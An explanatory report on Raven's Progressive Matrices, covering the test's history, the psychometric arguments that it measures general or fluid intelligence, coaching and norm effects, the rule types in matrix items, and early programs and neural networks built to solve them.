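# Raven's Progressive Matrices as a Test of Fluid Intelligence and as a Benchmark for Machine Learning

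## What the test is and where it came from

Raven's Progressive Matrices is a family of non-verbal intelligence tests. Each question, or item, shows a pattern or a grid of figures with one piece missing, and the test taker picks the missing piece from a small set of candidates. The psychologist John C. Raven developed the first version in the 1930s. Psychologists now use the tests in clinics and in research on how people reason, and computer scientists have been writing programs to solve them since the 1960s. In the late 2010s, machine-learning researchers generated very large numbers of matrix items and trained neural networks on them to find out whether a machine could learn to reason abstractly. Psychologists treat a person's score as a sign of a general ability. Researchers disagree about whether a machine's score is a sign of anything similar, and the disagreement depends partly on details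 of how the test works for people.

### The matrix item

The simplest item format in Raven's own tests is one continuous pattern with a piece missing. The other formats are 2×2 or 3×3 grids of separate figures with the last position empty. According to Yang and Kunda's (2023) review, *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, the single patterns and 2×2 grids have six possible answers, and the 3×3 grids have eight. Researchers call the figures in the grid the context panels and the possible answers the answer panels.

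Suppose the top row of a 3×3 grid contains one circle, then two, then three. The middle row has one, two and three triangles, and the bottom row has one square, two squares and a gap. The missing panel has three squares. A regular pattern in how one attribute, such as number or size, changes across a row or column is called a rule, and harder items combine several. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022), in *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, work through a computer-generated item with three rules. Every row contains the same three shapes, the shapes within a row are all the same size, and the shade of the third shape in a row equals the sum of the shades of the first two. The right answer has to fit all three rules.

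The solver is not told what makes an answer right. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) point out in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, that someone could in principle find a reason to choose any of the candidates. In practice, the right answer tends to be the one with the simplest justification. The solver therefore has to come up with possible rules and judge which one explains the grid best.

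### A test for families, schools and noisy workplaces

Raven had studied with Charles Spearman, the psychologist who proposed that one general ability underlies performance on all mental tests. Raven designed his test to measure that ability, but a practical problem shaped its form at least as much as Spearman's theory did.

In the 1930s Raven was also studying with Lionel Penrose, a geneticist and psychiatrist, and needed a test for research into how far heredity and environment account for intellectual disability. He had to test many people, including parents and children of all ages from the same families, at home, at school or at work. The full-length intelligence tests of the time, such as those in the tradition of the French psychologist Alfred Binet, took hours per session. Some participants could not read, and many workplaces were too noisy for an examiner to ask questions aloud.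 Raven therefore needed a short test with wordless items and a task that was as close to self-evident as possible.

This account comes from Yang and Kunda, who draw mainly on the test manuals, so it is largely the developers' own version of events. Sources differ slightly on when the test was introduced. Barrett and colleagues say 1936, the year of Raven's master's thesis at the University of London on mental tests in genetic studies, but the first version was published in 1938. Barrett and colleagues also credit Raven's wife, Mary Wild, with helping to develop the matrices, and named one of their neural networks after her.

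Raven's second aim came from the theory. Nobody can observe a general ability directly. One way to estimate it is to give people several different kinds of test and combine the results with suitable weights, but this is slow and leaves the tester to choose the weights. Raven wanted to use a single kind of question instead, and wrote in personal notes of "a series of overlapping homogeneous problems whose solutions required different abilities". The problems would be homogeneous in that the figures and the relations between them stayed alike from one item to the next, while the difficulty varied widely. If the difficulty rises in even steps, the items work rather like the marks on a ruler. A person who fails one item is less likely to solve the harder ones, and the point where the successes run out gives a measurement. The first order of the items was necessarily rough. As more people took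 the test, the developers could use the results to estimate each item's difficulty more precisely and revise the order.

### The ladder, and why the examiner does not explain

The Standard Progressive Matrices, the version Raven published in 1938, has 60 items in five sets of twelve, labelled A to E. Each set has its own theme. The items get harder within a set, and the sets get harder from A to E.

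The real items are confidential, so Yang and Kunda drew imitations to show how the sequence runs. It begins with a single pattern that has a piece missing, which almost anyone can complete by matching what surrounds the gap. An item soon afterwards still looks like a single picture, but something in it changes from left to right and from top to bottom, so the solver has to start attending to relations instead of repeating what is already there. The test then moves to 2×2 grids. A person can solve the first of these largely by eye, but later ones depend on a more abstract relation. Set C introduces the 3×3 grid with an item that requires no harder reasoning than some of the items in sets A and B. Once the layout is familiar, the items move on to number, logical combinations of figures, and several rules at once.

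Each item thus prepares the solver for the next. The first items need no prior knowledge, so one test can serve people of very different ability. Yang and Kunda argue that the test measures a person's potential for learning, because the solver learns during the session most of what the later items require. On their reading, the order of the items is part of the measurement. The matrix sections of larger test batteries have to be brief and may not preserve this progression.

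The same reasoning explains an odd feature of the instructions. At the start, the examiner goes through a practice item with the test-taker, says that only one of the answers completes the pattern correctly, and shows which one, but never says why it is correct or how to find it. This is true of every procedure in the manuals, whether the examiner uses words or gestures and whether people take the test alone or in a group. The practice item is there to teach the format, which is choosing a piece to fill the gap. The examiner does not explain the pattern because working out what it is, and what would complete it, is the ability the test is meant to measure. Yang and Kunda also cite a stronger form of the argument, from a 2008 paper on the theoretical basis of the tests: it is misleading even to describe the items as problems to solve, because a person has to make some sense of the figures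 before there is a problem to see.

### The later versions

The Standard test covers a wide range of ability but separates people less finely at the top and bottom of that range than in the middle. Two more tests appeared in 1947 to deal with this.

The Coloured Progressive Matrices is easier than the Standard test. It keeps the Standard's sets A and B and adds a new set of twelve items, Ab, between them, for 36 items in all. Examiners often give it to children under eleven, so it is coloured to look interesting. They also use it with elderly people and people with an intellectual disability or brain injury. It comes as a printed book or as a set of boards, on which the test-taker fits a movable piece into a gap. The examiner can demonstrate the task on the boards without speaking, which helps with people who are deaf or who cannot communicate for some other reason.

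The Advanced Progressive Matrices began as a 1943 draft for the British War Office Selection Boards, which wanted a test that would distinguish better among high scorers. It has two parts. Set I has twelve items that cover the themes of the Standard test. An examiner can use it as a warm-up, or to sort people roughly into the lowest tenth, the middle 80% and the highest tenth before deciding which test to give them next. Set II, the harder part, had 48 items in 1947, but the 1962 revision dropped twelve that contributed nothing to the spread of scores.

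Two problems led to the new editions of 1998. First, the tests had become so well known that people could get coaching or memorise the answers, which is serious when a school place or a job depends on the result. The publishers responded with parallel versions of the Standard and Coloured tests. Their new items match the old ones in difficulty, both individually and overall, so that psychologists could keep using decades of existing data for comparison. Second, scores on many intelligence tests, including the Standard Progressive Matrices, had risen steadily over several decades, and too many people were now scoring near the top for the test to distinguish between them. To address this, the Standard Progressive Matrices Plus keeps sets A and B unchanged and replaces moderately difficult items in the other three sets with harder ones.

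The way an examiner gives the test also affects scores. People score slightly lower alone with an examiner than in a group, which Yang and Kunda attribute to the emotional effect of being watched. But in an individual session, the examiner can check that the person understands the task and see whether they are working by trial and error. Most sessions have no time limit, or a generous one, because the evidence suggests that time pressure makes scores less valid. However, examiners have set a time limit on Set II of the Advanced test, after practice on Set I, to measure speed of intellectual work. A report that a person or program "scored 80% on Raven's" is therefore incomplete, and Yang and Kunda urge AI researchers to say which test they used and how they gave it.

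### Neural networks, training and guessing

Most of the systems discussed later in this report are neural networks, which are computer programs that pass information through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. For a matrix item, the first layer receives the pixels of the panels, each later layer transforms the output of the one before, and the last layer typically produces a score for each answer panel. The network's answer is the panel with the highest score.

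The network learns to solve the items from examples, rather than following a method written by a programmer. It starts with weights that are useless for the task, and a training algorithm improves them. The algorithm runs the network on an example, compares the output with the correct answer, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After many examples, the layers pick out useful features of the input. In a network for images, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the early layers might detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into more complex patterns such as faces.

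The examples used to make these adjustments are the training data. The test data are other examples that researchers hold back until training is over, because neural networks are very good at memorising and a high score on the training items might reflect only memorisation. Raven's hand-drawn items are far too few for training and testing a network; Małkiński and Mańdziuk doubt that they would be enough to train even simple statistical models. Researchers therefore use computer-generated collections. Barrett and colleagues built one with 1.2 million items for training, 200,000 for testing, and 20,000 for choosing between settings of the network during training.

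A score on such items means little without the chance level, the average score from pure guessing. This is one in eight, or 12.5%, with eight answer panels and about 16.7% with six. The Standard Progressive Matrices has 24 items with six answers and then 36 with eight, so someone who guessed throughout would get 8.5 items right on average, and could get 11 or 12 with a little luck. Luck matters much less with a large test set. Over 200,000 items with eight answers each, a guesser would almost never score more than a quarter of a percentage point away from 12.5%, so a network that scores even 14% is using some information in the items, though not necessarily the rule. Percentages are also hard to compare between tests with different numbers of answers. *MuseBench* (Fan, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models interpret film and other arts, deals with this by rescaling scores on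 its single-answer questions so that guessing averages zero.

Ordinary training resembles the examiner's practice items in that the network learns which answer was correct but gets no explanation. However, a person is supposed to take the test with no experience of it beyond a demonstration or two, while Barrett and colleagues' networks had more than a million items to learn from. Barrett and colleagues declined to give a human score for comparison because they thought this difference would make it misleading. In informal trials, people with a lot of experience of such tests could score above 80%, while those who had no such experience often struggled.

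## Fluid intelligence and how a score comes to stand for it

Many tests resemble the work they predict. The US military's aptitude test for recruits includes electronics and mechanics because technical jobs in the army require them. Raven's test has people complete grids of shapes, which few of them ever need to do otherwise. Yang and Kunda explain that Raven started from a theory about an ability nobody can observe. The claim that his test measures this ability rests on the theory and on correlations between people's scores on different tests.

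### Spearman's terms and Cattell's

Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* traces this observation to his data on children's school grades. Spearman attributed the pattern to a single factor, general intelligence, or g.

Spearman distinguished two abilities within g. Eductive ability is the ability to make sense of confusing material by finding relations in it. Reproductive ability is the ability to take in, recall and reuse information and skills. Raven wrote the matrices to test eductive ability and the Mill Hill Vocabulary Scale to test reproductive ability.

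The psychologist Raymond Cattell published the other pair of terms in 1943. Fluid intelligence is the ability to grasp complex relations when a person can't recall a ready answer. Crystallized intelligence consists of habits of judgement in a particular field that a person acquired by using fluid intelligence but can now apply without fresh insight. Someone meeting simultaneous equations for the first time needs fluid intelligence, while an accountant checking a familiar type of balance sheet relies mostly on crystallized intelligence. Cattell thought that fluid ability grows until adolescence and then slowly declines, so that adults do their best work with crystallized ability.

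In *Hebb and Cattell*, Brown (2016) uses the two men's letters to argue that Cattell took much of his theory of fluid and crystallized intelligence from the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb and renamed it. Hebb had been testing people after brain surgery. One patient, a thirty-year-old man, had lost part of his right temporal lobe in an operation for epilepsy. He scored 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests, better than about 93% of people, but below average on several nonverbal tests, so a single intelligence score would have hidden the damage.

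Psychologists often treat "eductive" and "fluid" as synonyms, and do the same with "reproductive" and "crystallized." The definitions are similar, but Yang and Kunda point out that the theories behind them differ. Spearman's two abilities are components that have to work together in one system, which fails if either of them fails. Cattell's are statistical factors, meaning dimensions whose influence a researcher can separate. Yang and Kunda compare them to height and weight, which are correlated, though a statistician can still estimate their separate and shared contributions to athletic ability. Components are more like the length and width of a rectangle, where it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the area comes from the length. So a researcher who reports that fluid intelligence explains a certain share of the differences in exam results has assumed Cattell's theory, and could not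 substitute "eductive ability" without changing the theory.

Neither account fully fits the evidence on development. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with higher vocabulary scores gained more in matrix reasoning, and those with higher matrix scores gained more in vocabulary. Each ability seems to help the other grow, though the two are distinct enough to measure separately.

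Most psychologists now place both of Cattell's factors in the larger Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, several broad abilities above them, and g at the top. Reasoning in this model covers deduction and planning as well as finding patterns, and no single task is equivalent to it (Freiesleben, 2026, *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*).

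### From correlated scores to an unseen ability

The argument that a matrix score measures g starts with differences between people. Suppose several hundred people take a matrix test, a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test. A researcher can calculate the correlation between any two tests, which is 0 if the scores have no linear relation and 1 if they rise together perfectly. Correlations between mental tests are nearly always positive, even when the tests look very different. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* ranks it among the best-replicated findings in psychology.

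The next step is to infer a factor. In the simplest model, each score depends partly on g and partly on something peculiar to that test. The correlation between a test and g is the test's loading. If g is all that two tests have in common, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings. With invented loadings of 0.8 for matrices, 0.7 for vocabulary and 0.6 for arithmetic, the three correlations would be 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Researchers can't observe g, but they can estimate the loadings from the correlations. Multiplying the two correlations that involve matrices and dividing by the third gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, and the square root of that is 0.8, the loading for matrices. With more than three tests, the data can also refute the model, because one set of loadings has to reproduce all the correlations.

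A test that correlates strongly with all the others will have a high loading and can stand in for the whole collection, which is the argument for using the matrices. Yang and Kunda call them the best single-format intelligence test because their scores correlate highly with those of other common tests. They cite a map of ability tests by Snow and colleagues (1984), which has Raven's near the centre. Tests with strongly correlated scores lie close together on such a map, so a test in the middle has something in common with those on every side. Lozano, Embretson and Revuelta (2025) write in *An Analysis of Individual Differences in Within-Test Practice Effects in Progressive Matrices* that this central position has led many experts to consider the Advanced version the best measure of general intelligence. In Spearman's theory, either eductive ability or the ability tested by vocabulary can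 be used to measure g. Matrices are preferred because they happen to have the better correlations, not because eductive ability is the more important half of g.

However, part of what matrix tests measure seems to be particular to matrix tests. Lozano and colleagues report a correlation of 0.48 between the Advanced test and a battery of varied tests that loads highly on g. The correlation between the Advanced test and a different matrix test is 0.78. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in one score that the other can predict, which is about 23% for the battery and about 61% for the other matrix test. Gonthier (2022), in *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing*, notes that matrix tests also correlate substantially with tests of spatial ability and suggests calling Raven's a "visuo-spatial test of *g*" rather than a test of g.

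Papers often state confidently that the test is valid without presenting the evidence. Yang and Kunda say that the validity studies would fill a book and that they will "simply claim" the test is well validated. *A Psychometric Analysis of Raven's Colored Progressive Matrices* calls the Coloured version one of the most valid measures of g, and supports this with citations rather than a review of the evidence. Studies that use the test may not state the inference from score to ability at all. *The latent organization of white matter microstructure*, a brain-imaging study, measures fluid intelligence as the proportion of Raven's items a person solved. These works show how widely specialists accept this interpretation of the score, but they don't include enough evidence for a reader to check it.

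### What the factor might be

Even if the correlations are as strong as the test's supporters say, they do not show what causes them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) contrasts two ways to interpret a factor such as g. Mediocre thermometers give correlated readings because temperature affects all of them. An economic index also summarises many correlated figures, but it does not cause the companies in it to do well or badly. A high matrix score is an effect of g if g is like temperature, but if g is like an index, it is a convenient summary and something else has to explain why the scores correlate.

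One candidate explanation is the sampling theory, which goes back to the 1910s. It holds that any two mental tests draw on some of the same basic processes, and that this overlap is enough to make their scores correlate. Critics reply that some very narrow tests load highly on g, although they should draw on few processes, and that some obviously similar tests correlate only modestly. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust.

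Their own alternative, mutualism, borrows an equation from the study of animal and plant populations:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is a person's level in one ability, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is a limit that depends on genes and environment. The first term makes the ability grow and then level off. The second makes it grow faster when other abilities are higher, with Mᵢⱼ as the strength of ability j's effect. A larger vocabulary might make it easier to reason, for example, and better reasoning might make it easier to learn words. In their simulations, van der Maas and colleagues made the limits for different abilities uncorrelated, so nobody began with a general advantage, but the abilities still became positively correlated.

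If all the abilities help each other equally, the mutualism model implies the same pattern of correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. Correlations alone could not then distinguish the two, so researchers need other evidence, such as how abilities develop. Gignac objected that g is already stable from the age of three, when mutualism would predict weaker correlations than later in childhood. Van der Maas and Kan published a rebuttal, and van der Maas and colleagues accept that all three explanations may be partly right.

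A matrix score can help predict other scores whichever explanation is correct. But it measures a single underlying quantity only if the first explanation is correct, and researchers have not agreed in a century of work on what that quantity would be. Van der Maas and colleagues also warn against inferring how one mind works from differences between people. One factor can describe how people differ even if nobody's brain contains a single general-intelligence module.

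### Coaching, practice and familiarity

Reading a score as ability also assumes that other differences between the test-takers matter little. Cattell and his co-workers listed those differences in 1941. In their formula, as Brown reports it, performance on an intelligence test is

P = G + dG + c + t + f + fv + e + K

G is innate general ability and dG is what the environment has added to it. The other terms are mostly unwanted influences on the score: closeness to the culture of the test (c), familiarity with tests (t), temporary states such as tiredness (f), motivation (fv) and chance (e). K covers special abilities.

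Researchers have since measured t in some detail. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, summarise meta-analyses and large studies of mental ability tests in general. The table gives the gains they report, with conversions to IQ points at the usual 15 points per standard deviation.

| Preparation | Gain in standard deviations | Approximate IQ points |
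|---|---|---|
| Learning the format only | negligible | 0 |
| Retaking the test in a different version | 0.22–0.23 | 3 |
| Retaking the identical test | 0.37–0.42 | 6 |
| Practising on sample items | 0.22–0.40 | 3–6 |
| Coaching by an instructor | 0.33–0.64 | 5–10 |

For matrices, coaching usually means teaching the rules that test writers use. Krautter, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *Test Preparation in Figural Matrices Tests*, randomly assigned 287 people to four groups before an online matrix test. One group received no training, and the others received brief explanations of two easy rules, two difficult rules, or all four. The median person without training applied 88% of the rules correctly. Learning the easy rules made no difference, but learning only the difficult ones raised the median to 95%. That group also did better on the untaught easy rules. The group that learned all four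 reached 92%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Krautter and colleagues suggest that these people paid less attention to the difficult rules. Most participants were well educated and scored highly without help, so the effects might differ in a more typical group.

A gain like this could mean that people have become more able, that the second score is fairer because nerves and confusion no longer lower it, or that people have picked up a skill useful only on this kind of test. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* lists all three possibilities. Sommer and Arendasy find that the evidence favours the third: people learn which strategies suit which items, and the improvement does not spread to broader abilities. They also find that preparation leaves the correlations between tests unchanged. A coached person's score can therefore overstate their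 general ability even though the test keeps the statistical pattern that justified it. Memorising leaked items is worse, because the test may then begin to measure long-term memory. The publishers introduced parallel versions in 1998 in response to both problems.

Familiarity also varies with culture and schooling, the c in Cattell's formula. Gonthier argues that even a test without words depends on conventions people have to learn, such as reading a grid of pictures in rows from left to right, although psychologists have often assumed that such a test must be fair to everyone. Teenagers in one Ghanaian study scored close to an English sample on Raven's, but only after a long period of getting used to the test. A review of African studies that Gonthier cites found that Raven's had a lower loading on g there than in Western samples. If so, the correlational argument is weaker for some populations.

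A raw score means little until a psychologist compares it with norms, the scores of a reference sample, and the result can depend heavily on who was in that sample. In *Challenging existing Raven's norms based on children attending government schools in India*, Vogelzang, Wigdorowitz and Tsimpli (2026) compared 1,752 government-school pupils with the published Indian norms for the Coloured test, and 78.5% fell in the bottom tenth. The norms came from 338 children, all at private schools, and 94.1% of their parents had at least a diploma or degree. About two-thirds of Indian pupils attend government schools. Vogelzang and colleagues concluded that the norms were at fault and produced new ones for ages 8 to 11. These allow a fairer comparison among similar children, but a psychologist still cannot tell from them how much of a low score comes from unfamiliarity with such puzzles.

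### Why scores rose

The rise in scores that led to the harder Standard test of 1998 raises a similar question about people born at different times. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* gives worldwide gains between 1909 and 2013 of about 35 IQ points for fluid intelligence and 25 for crystallized. Taken at face value, the first figure means that an average person from 1909 would score 65 against the norms of 2013, low enough today to raise the question of an intellectual disability. Fluid scores also rose more than crystallized ones, which is odd because fluid tests should depend least on what people have learned.

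According to Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, the explanations researchers cite most often are better nutrition around birth, access to medical care and schooling. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* adds smaller families, exposure to technology, less lead in the blood, less disease, changes in how people approach tests, and more children with genetically dissimilar parents. *It Runs in the Family* describes the early attempts to explain the pattern as not fully successful. A complete explanation must also cover the recent decline in scores in some places, and *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a synthesis that found declines in 13 countries.

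Some of these causes could have made people more intelligent, while others might only have made them better at tests. *To g or Not to g?* describes this dispute. Some researchers call the rise "hollow", meaning that people improved on particular subtests but not in general ability. Others expect uneven gains because better conditions let people specialise. Andrzejewski and colleagues note that most studies have found smaller gains on tests with higher loadings on g, which fits the first view better. Their own data, from 1,392 Austrians tested between 2005 and 2018, are less conclusive. Scores rose in every area. The share of the variation that a single factor explained fell from 90.8% to 89.2%, but the fall was not statistically significant.

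Fox and Mitchum (2014), in *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores*, propose more specifically that later generations find it easier to match things that are alike only in an abstract way. In the letter series *aybycydy*, the repeated *y* makes the pattern visible. In *abbacddceff*, no letter carries over from one group to the next, so the solver has to see that each group has the same arrangement: first letter, second, second, first. The next letter is *e*.

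Fox and Mitchum compared 511 Americans born by 1920 with 723 born from 1921 to 1940, all aged 58 to 79 when they took the tests. The later group scored about 6 IQ points higher overall. Among people of the same overall ability, those in the later group did better on the abstract part, so the same total reflected a different mix of strengths in the two groups. This study used series of letters and words. An earlier study by the same researchers used matrix items and had consistent results, but it could not separate a person's generation from their age. If they are right, identical Raven's scores from 1940 and 2000 may not reflect the same ability.

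### General ability or the potential to learn

Yang and Kunda interpret the score on the Standard test somewhat differently, as a measure of learning potential. They compare the test to a school career in miniature. They prefer "potential" to "ability" because potential develops under the influence of the environment and includes the desire to learn and the courage to face new problems. They still hold that the test assesses eductive ability, and through it general intelligence (g), by measuring how far a person can learn within a guided series of items.

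If people learn the rules as they go, a rule should become easier each time they meet it. Lozano and colleagues tested this with 765 military recruits' answers to 34 matrix items. They used a statistical model to estimate each rule's starting difficulty and how much each earlier encounter changed it. The rule in which a quantity rises or falls steadily across a row became easier. Adding or subtracting figures became easier for only 19% of the recruits, and two other rules became harder, perhaps because people were tired or losing interest. In an earlier study of the Advanced Progressive Matrices, Lozano and Revuelta found that every rule became harder.

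This is weak support for the learning view, though neither study used the Standard test, where Yang and Kunda think people learn mostly from the easy opening sets. The two views may be connected, since the recruits who improved at adding and subtracting figures tended to score higher on a general ability battery, with a correlation of 0.25. Able people may be better at learning during the test, in which case a single score could reflect both ability and learning.

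The views differ more clearly on why coaching is a problem. If the score is a sign of general ability, coaching inflates it by teaching a skill that has no wider use. If the score measures learning during the session, a coached person has already done some of that learning elsewhere, with help, and the examiner cannot tell how much.

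## What a matrix item requires of the solver

To solve a matrix item, a person has to see what is in each panel and work out how the panels relate. Yang and Kunda call these perceptual and conceptual processing. In Raven's harder items, nearly all the difficulty is conceptual. Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, recorded what students said as they worked through items from the Advanced test. The students had no trouble recognising squares, lines and angles, but found it hard to decide which figures belonged together and what rule governed them. A computer program can fail at either stage, and some early programmers avoided the perceptual stage by describing the figures to the program themselves.

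### The main types of rule

Carpenter and colleagues sorted the Advanced items by the rules behind them. Five types of rule covered 32 of the 34 items they studied, and designers of computer-generated items have since adapted the list. The table shows the types now in common use. In the examples for OR, AND and XOR, the first panel contains a cross and a ring, and the second contains a ring and a dot.

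| Rule | What is true of each row | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | An attribute keeps the same value | Three large shapes, then three small ones in the next row |
| Progression | A value rises or falls in steady steps | One dot, two dots, three dots |
| Arithmetic | The third value is the sum or difference of the first two | Two dots, three dots, five dots |
| Distribution of three values | The same three values appear in every row, in any order | A circle, a square and a triangle |
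| OR | The third panel has every figure found in either of the first two | Cross, ring and dot |
| AND | The third panel has only the figures found in both | Ring |
| XOR ("exclusive or") | The third panel has the figures found in exactly one of the first two | Cross and dot |

The 1990 list by Carpenter and colleagues included XOR as "distribution of two values", because each figure in such a row appears in exactly two of the three panels. It did not include AND, which Barrett and colleagues added for DeepMind's dataset. OR is close to what Carpenter and colleagues called figure addition, in which the solver lays the figures in one panel over those in another. RAVEN, a dataset from 2019, added an arithmetic rule, which works on quantities instead. If the first two panels each have a circle in the same place, overlaying them gives one circle, but adding the numbers gives two.

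### A worked item

Suppose all the shapes in this item are the same size and shade.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | one circle | two squares | three triangles |
| Middle row | two squares | two triangles | four circles |
| Bottom row | three triangles | one circle | ? |

The solver first has to notice what varies, which here is the number and type of shapes. Size and shade are constant, so they need no further thought.

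The solver can start with the number of shapes in each panel. The top row goes 1, 2, 3, which fits at least three of the rules. The number could rise by one each time, the third number could be the sum of the first two, or every row could contain 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The middle row goes 2, 2, 4, which rules out the first and third of these, but addition still works because 2 + 2 = 4. In the bottom row, 3 + 1 = 4, so the missing panel should have four shapes.

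For type, the top row has a circle, a square and a triangle, which might be a distribution of three values. The middle row has the same three types in a different order, which confirms this. The bottom row already has triangles and a circle, so the missing shapes are squares. The answer is four squares.

The solver has to remember the "four" while working out the "squares". Test writers exploit this with some wrong answers that satisfy one rule and break another, such as four circles or three squares. The solver also has to treat number and type separately. Someone who follows the squares from row to row will find two in the top row and two in the middle row, and might expect two more at the bottom.

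### Why the answer is not five squares

There is also a case for five squares. In both complete rows, the right-hand panel has two more shapes than the left-hand one (1 + 2 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 4). The same rule gives 3 + 2 = 5 in the bottom row. Five would also continue the right-hand column, which so far goes 3, 4.

Four is preferable because its justification is simpler. "Add the first two numbers" uses all three panels and nothing else, whereas "add two to the first number" requires an unexplained two and doesn't use the number in the middle panel. Małkiński and Mańdziuk call this preference for the simplest justification Occam's razor.

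However, a good justification has to explain what varies in the grid as well as be simple. "Every panel contains shapes" is simpler than either rule, but it fits every answer panel, so it can't be used to choose between them. Balancing simplicity against explanation is partly a matter of judgement, so a careful test writer would not offer five squares as an answer.

Knowing the conventions also helps. Addition across a row is a standard rule in these tests, while adding two and ignoring the middle panel is not, so an experienced test-taker might never consider five. This may be one reason coaching works. For computer-generated items, the rules the generating program used determine which answer is correct, as Barrett and colleagues note.

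Sometimes two rules lead to the same answer. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a row of arrows pointing to twelve, four and eight o'clock. A solver could see this as a steady rotation of 120 degrees or as a set of three directions that recurs in every row. A correct answer therefore does not always reveal which rule the solver found.

### How people work through an item

Carpenter and colleagues tracked the eye movements of twelve students as they talked through the items. On one of the easier items, a student with an average score made 60 gazes, going back and forth between neighbouring panels and rescanning the rows. This student described the rules one at a time, usually several seconds apart. All the students worked piecemeal like this, whether they scored well or badly.

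The kind of rule affected how often the students made errors. They got 6% of items wrong when the only rule was a progression, which a person can spot by comparing two neighbouring panels, and 29% wrong when it was a distribution of three values, which requires looking at all three panels together. The number of rules mattered more. The error rate averaged 16% for items with one rule and 59% for those with three or four. The number of rules alone, not counting constants, accounted for 57% of the variation in difficulty between items.

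Carpenter and colleagues thought that items with several rules are hard because solvers have to keep track of what they have explained and what is left. To test this, they gave 45 students the Advanced test and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They taught the students a method for the puzzle in advance, so that the main difficulty was remembering a series of goals within goals. Errors on the puzzle correlated at 0.77 with errors on the matrices, which is close to the correlation between two sittings of Raven's test. The method still requires some abstraction, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, so the result may not be due to memory for goals alone. Even so, it suggests that much of what the matrices measure has little to do with shapes.

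Another source of difficulty is deciding which figures a rule applies to, which Carpenter and colleagues call correspondence finding. In one item they describe, the panels contain rectangles, curves and straight lines. The solver has to group these figures by orientation, because the more obvious grouping, by shape, yields no rules. In each row, one panel has one horizontal figure, another has two and another has three. The horizontal figures are also lines in one panel, curves in another and rectangles in another. The vertical figures follow the same two rules. In items with misleading or ambiguous cues of this kind, 74% of the errors came with signs that the student had grouped the figures wrongly or could not find a grouping.

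People also differ in when they look at the answer panels. Those with higher scores tended to work out what the missing panel should contain and then search for it, a strategy called constructive matching. Those with lower scores sometimes looked through the answers before finding the rules, especially on hard items. Trying out the answers and rejecting those that don't fit is called response elimination.

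### Programs that worked from descriptions

A programmer who wants a computer to solve matrix items has to spell out every step or find a way for the program to work it out. Evans (1964), in *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*, did this with a program called ANALOGY for a simpler, related problem: figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of five answers?

Evans supplied each drawing as a handwritten list of coordinates for its lines and arcs. He also chose the relations for the program to check, such as "inside", "above" and "to the left of". The first half of the program split each drawing into separate shapes, calculated the relations between them, and found which shapes were rotated, resized or reflected copies of others. It punched the results onto perhaps 15 or 20 cards. The second half received only these cards and searched for a rule, without using any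 information about what "inside" or "above" means in space.

In one problem, A has a dot above a triangle with a rectangle inside it. In B, the dot is gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. C has a dot above another shape with a Z inside it. One answer shows the Z to the left of that shape, and another shows the Z still inside it, without the dot. The rule "remove the dot" would justify the second answer, but it does not explain why the rectangle moved. Evans's program ANALOGY found the rules that could justify each answer, then scored them by how much of the change from A to B they preserved. It chose the answer with the Z on the left, as did everyone Evans had asked.

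The program was never run on a complete test, but Evans estimated that it would solve 15 to 20 of the 30 geometric analogies on a test for college-bound students. Those students' median score rose from 17 in ninth grade to 20 in twelfth.

In 1974, the psychologist Earl Hunt described two algorithms for Raven's own items. The Gestalt algorithm works on the picture, for example by continuing lines across the gap. The Analytic algorithm works on a description of each panel and checks the rows and columns against a set of rules. In both cases, the programmer provides the possible operations or rules, and the algorithm determines which fit. Hunt noted that the picture-based methods could solve the first few items in Set I of the Advanced test but not the later ones.

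Carpenter and colleagues wrote two programs to test their theory of how students solve the items. FAIRAVEN was meant to perform like the median student in their sample, and BETTERAVEN like the best. The researchers supplied a description of every panel, based on the words a separate group had used for the figures. They also supplied the types of rule, four for FAIRAVEN and all five for BETTERAVEN. The programs worked out which figures corresponded, which rules applied, and what the missing panel should contain.

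FAIRAVEN first matches figures with the same name, such as lines with lines, then pairs any figures left over. It compares neighbouring panels, searches for a rule that fits the pattern of similarities and differences, and repeats this for each attribute. After two rows, it generalizes the rules and applies them to the third. It solved 23 of the 34 items, the same as the median student. But it could not try another grouping if the first one failed, and it failed to keep track when it worked on several rules at once.

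BETTERAVEN has an extra component that sets goals, records progress and abandons hypotheses that do not work. It looks for one rule at a time. It also allows a figure to have no counterpart in another panel, which it needs for XOR. It solved 32 items and missed the two that did not fit any of the five rule types.

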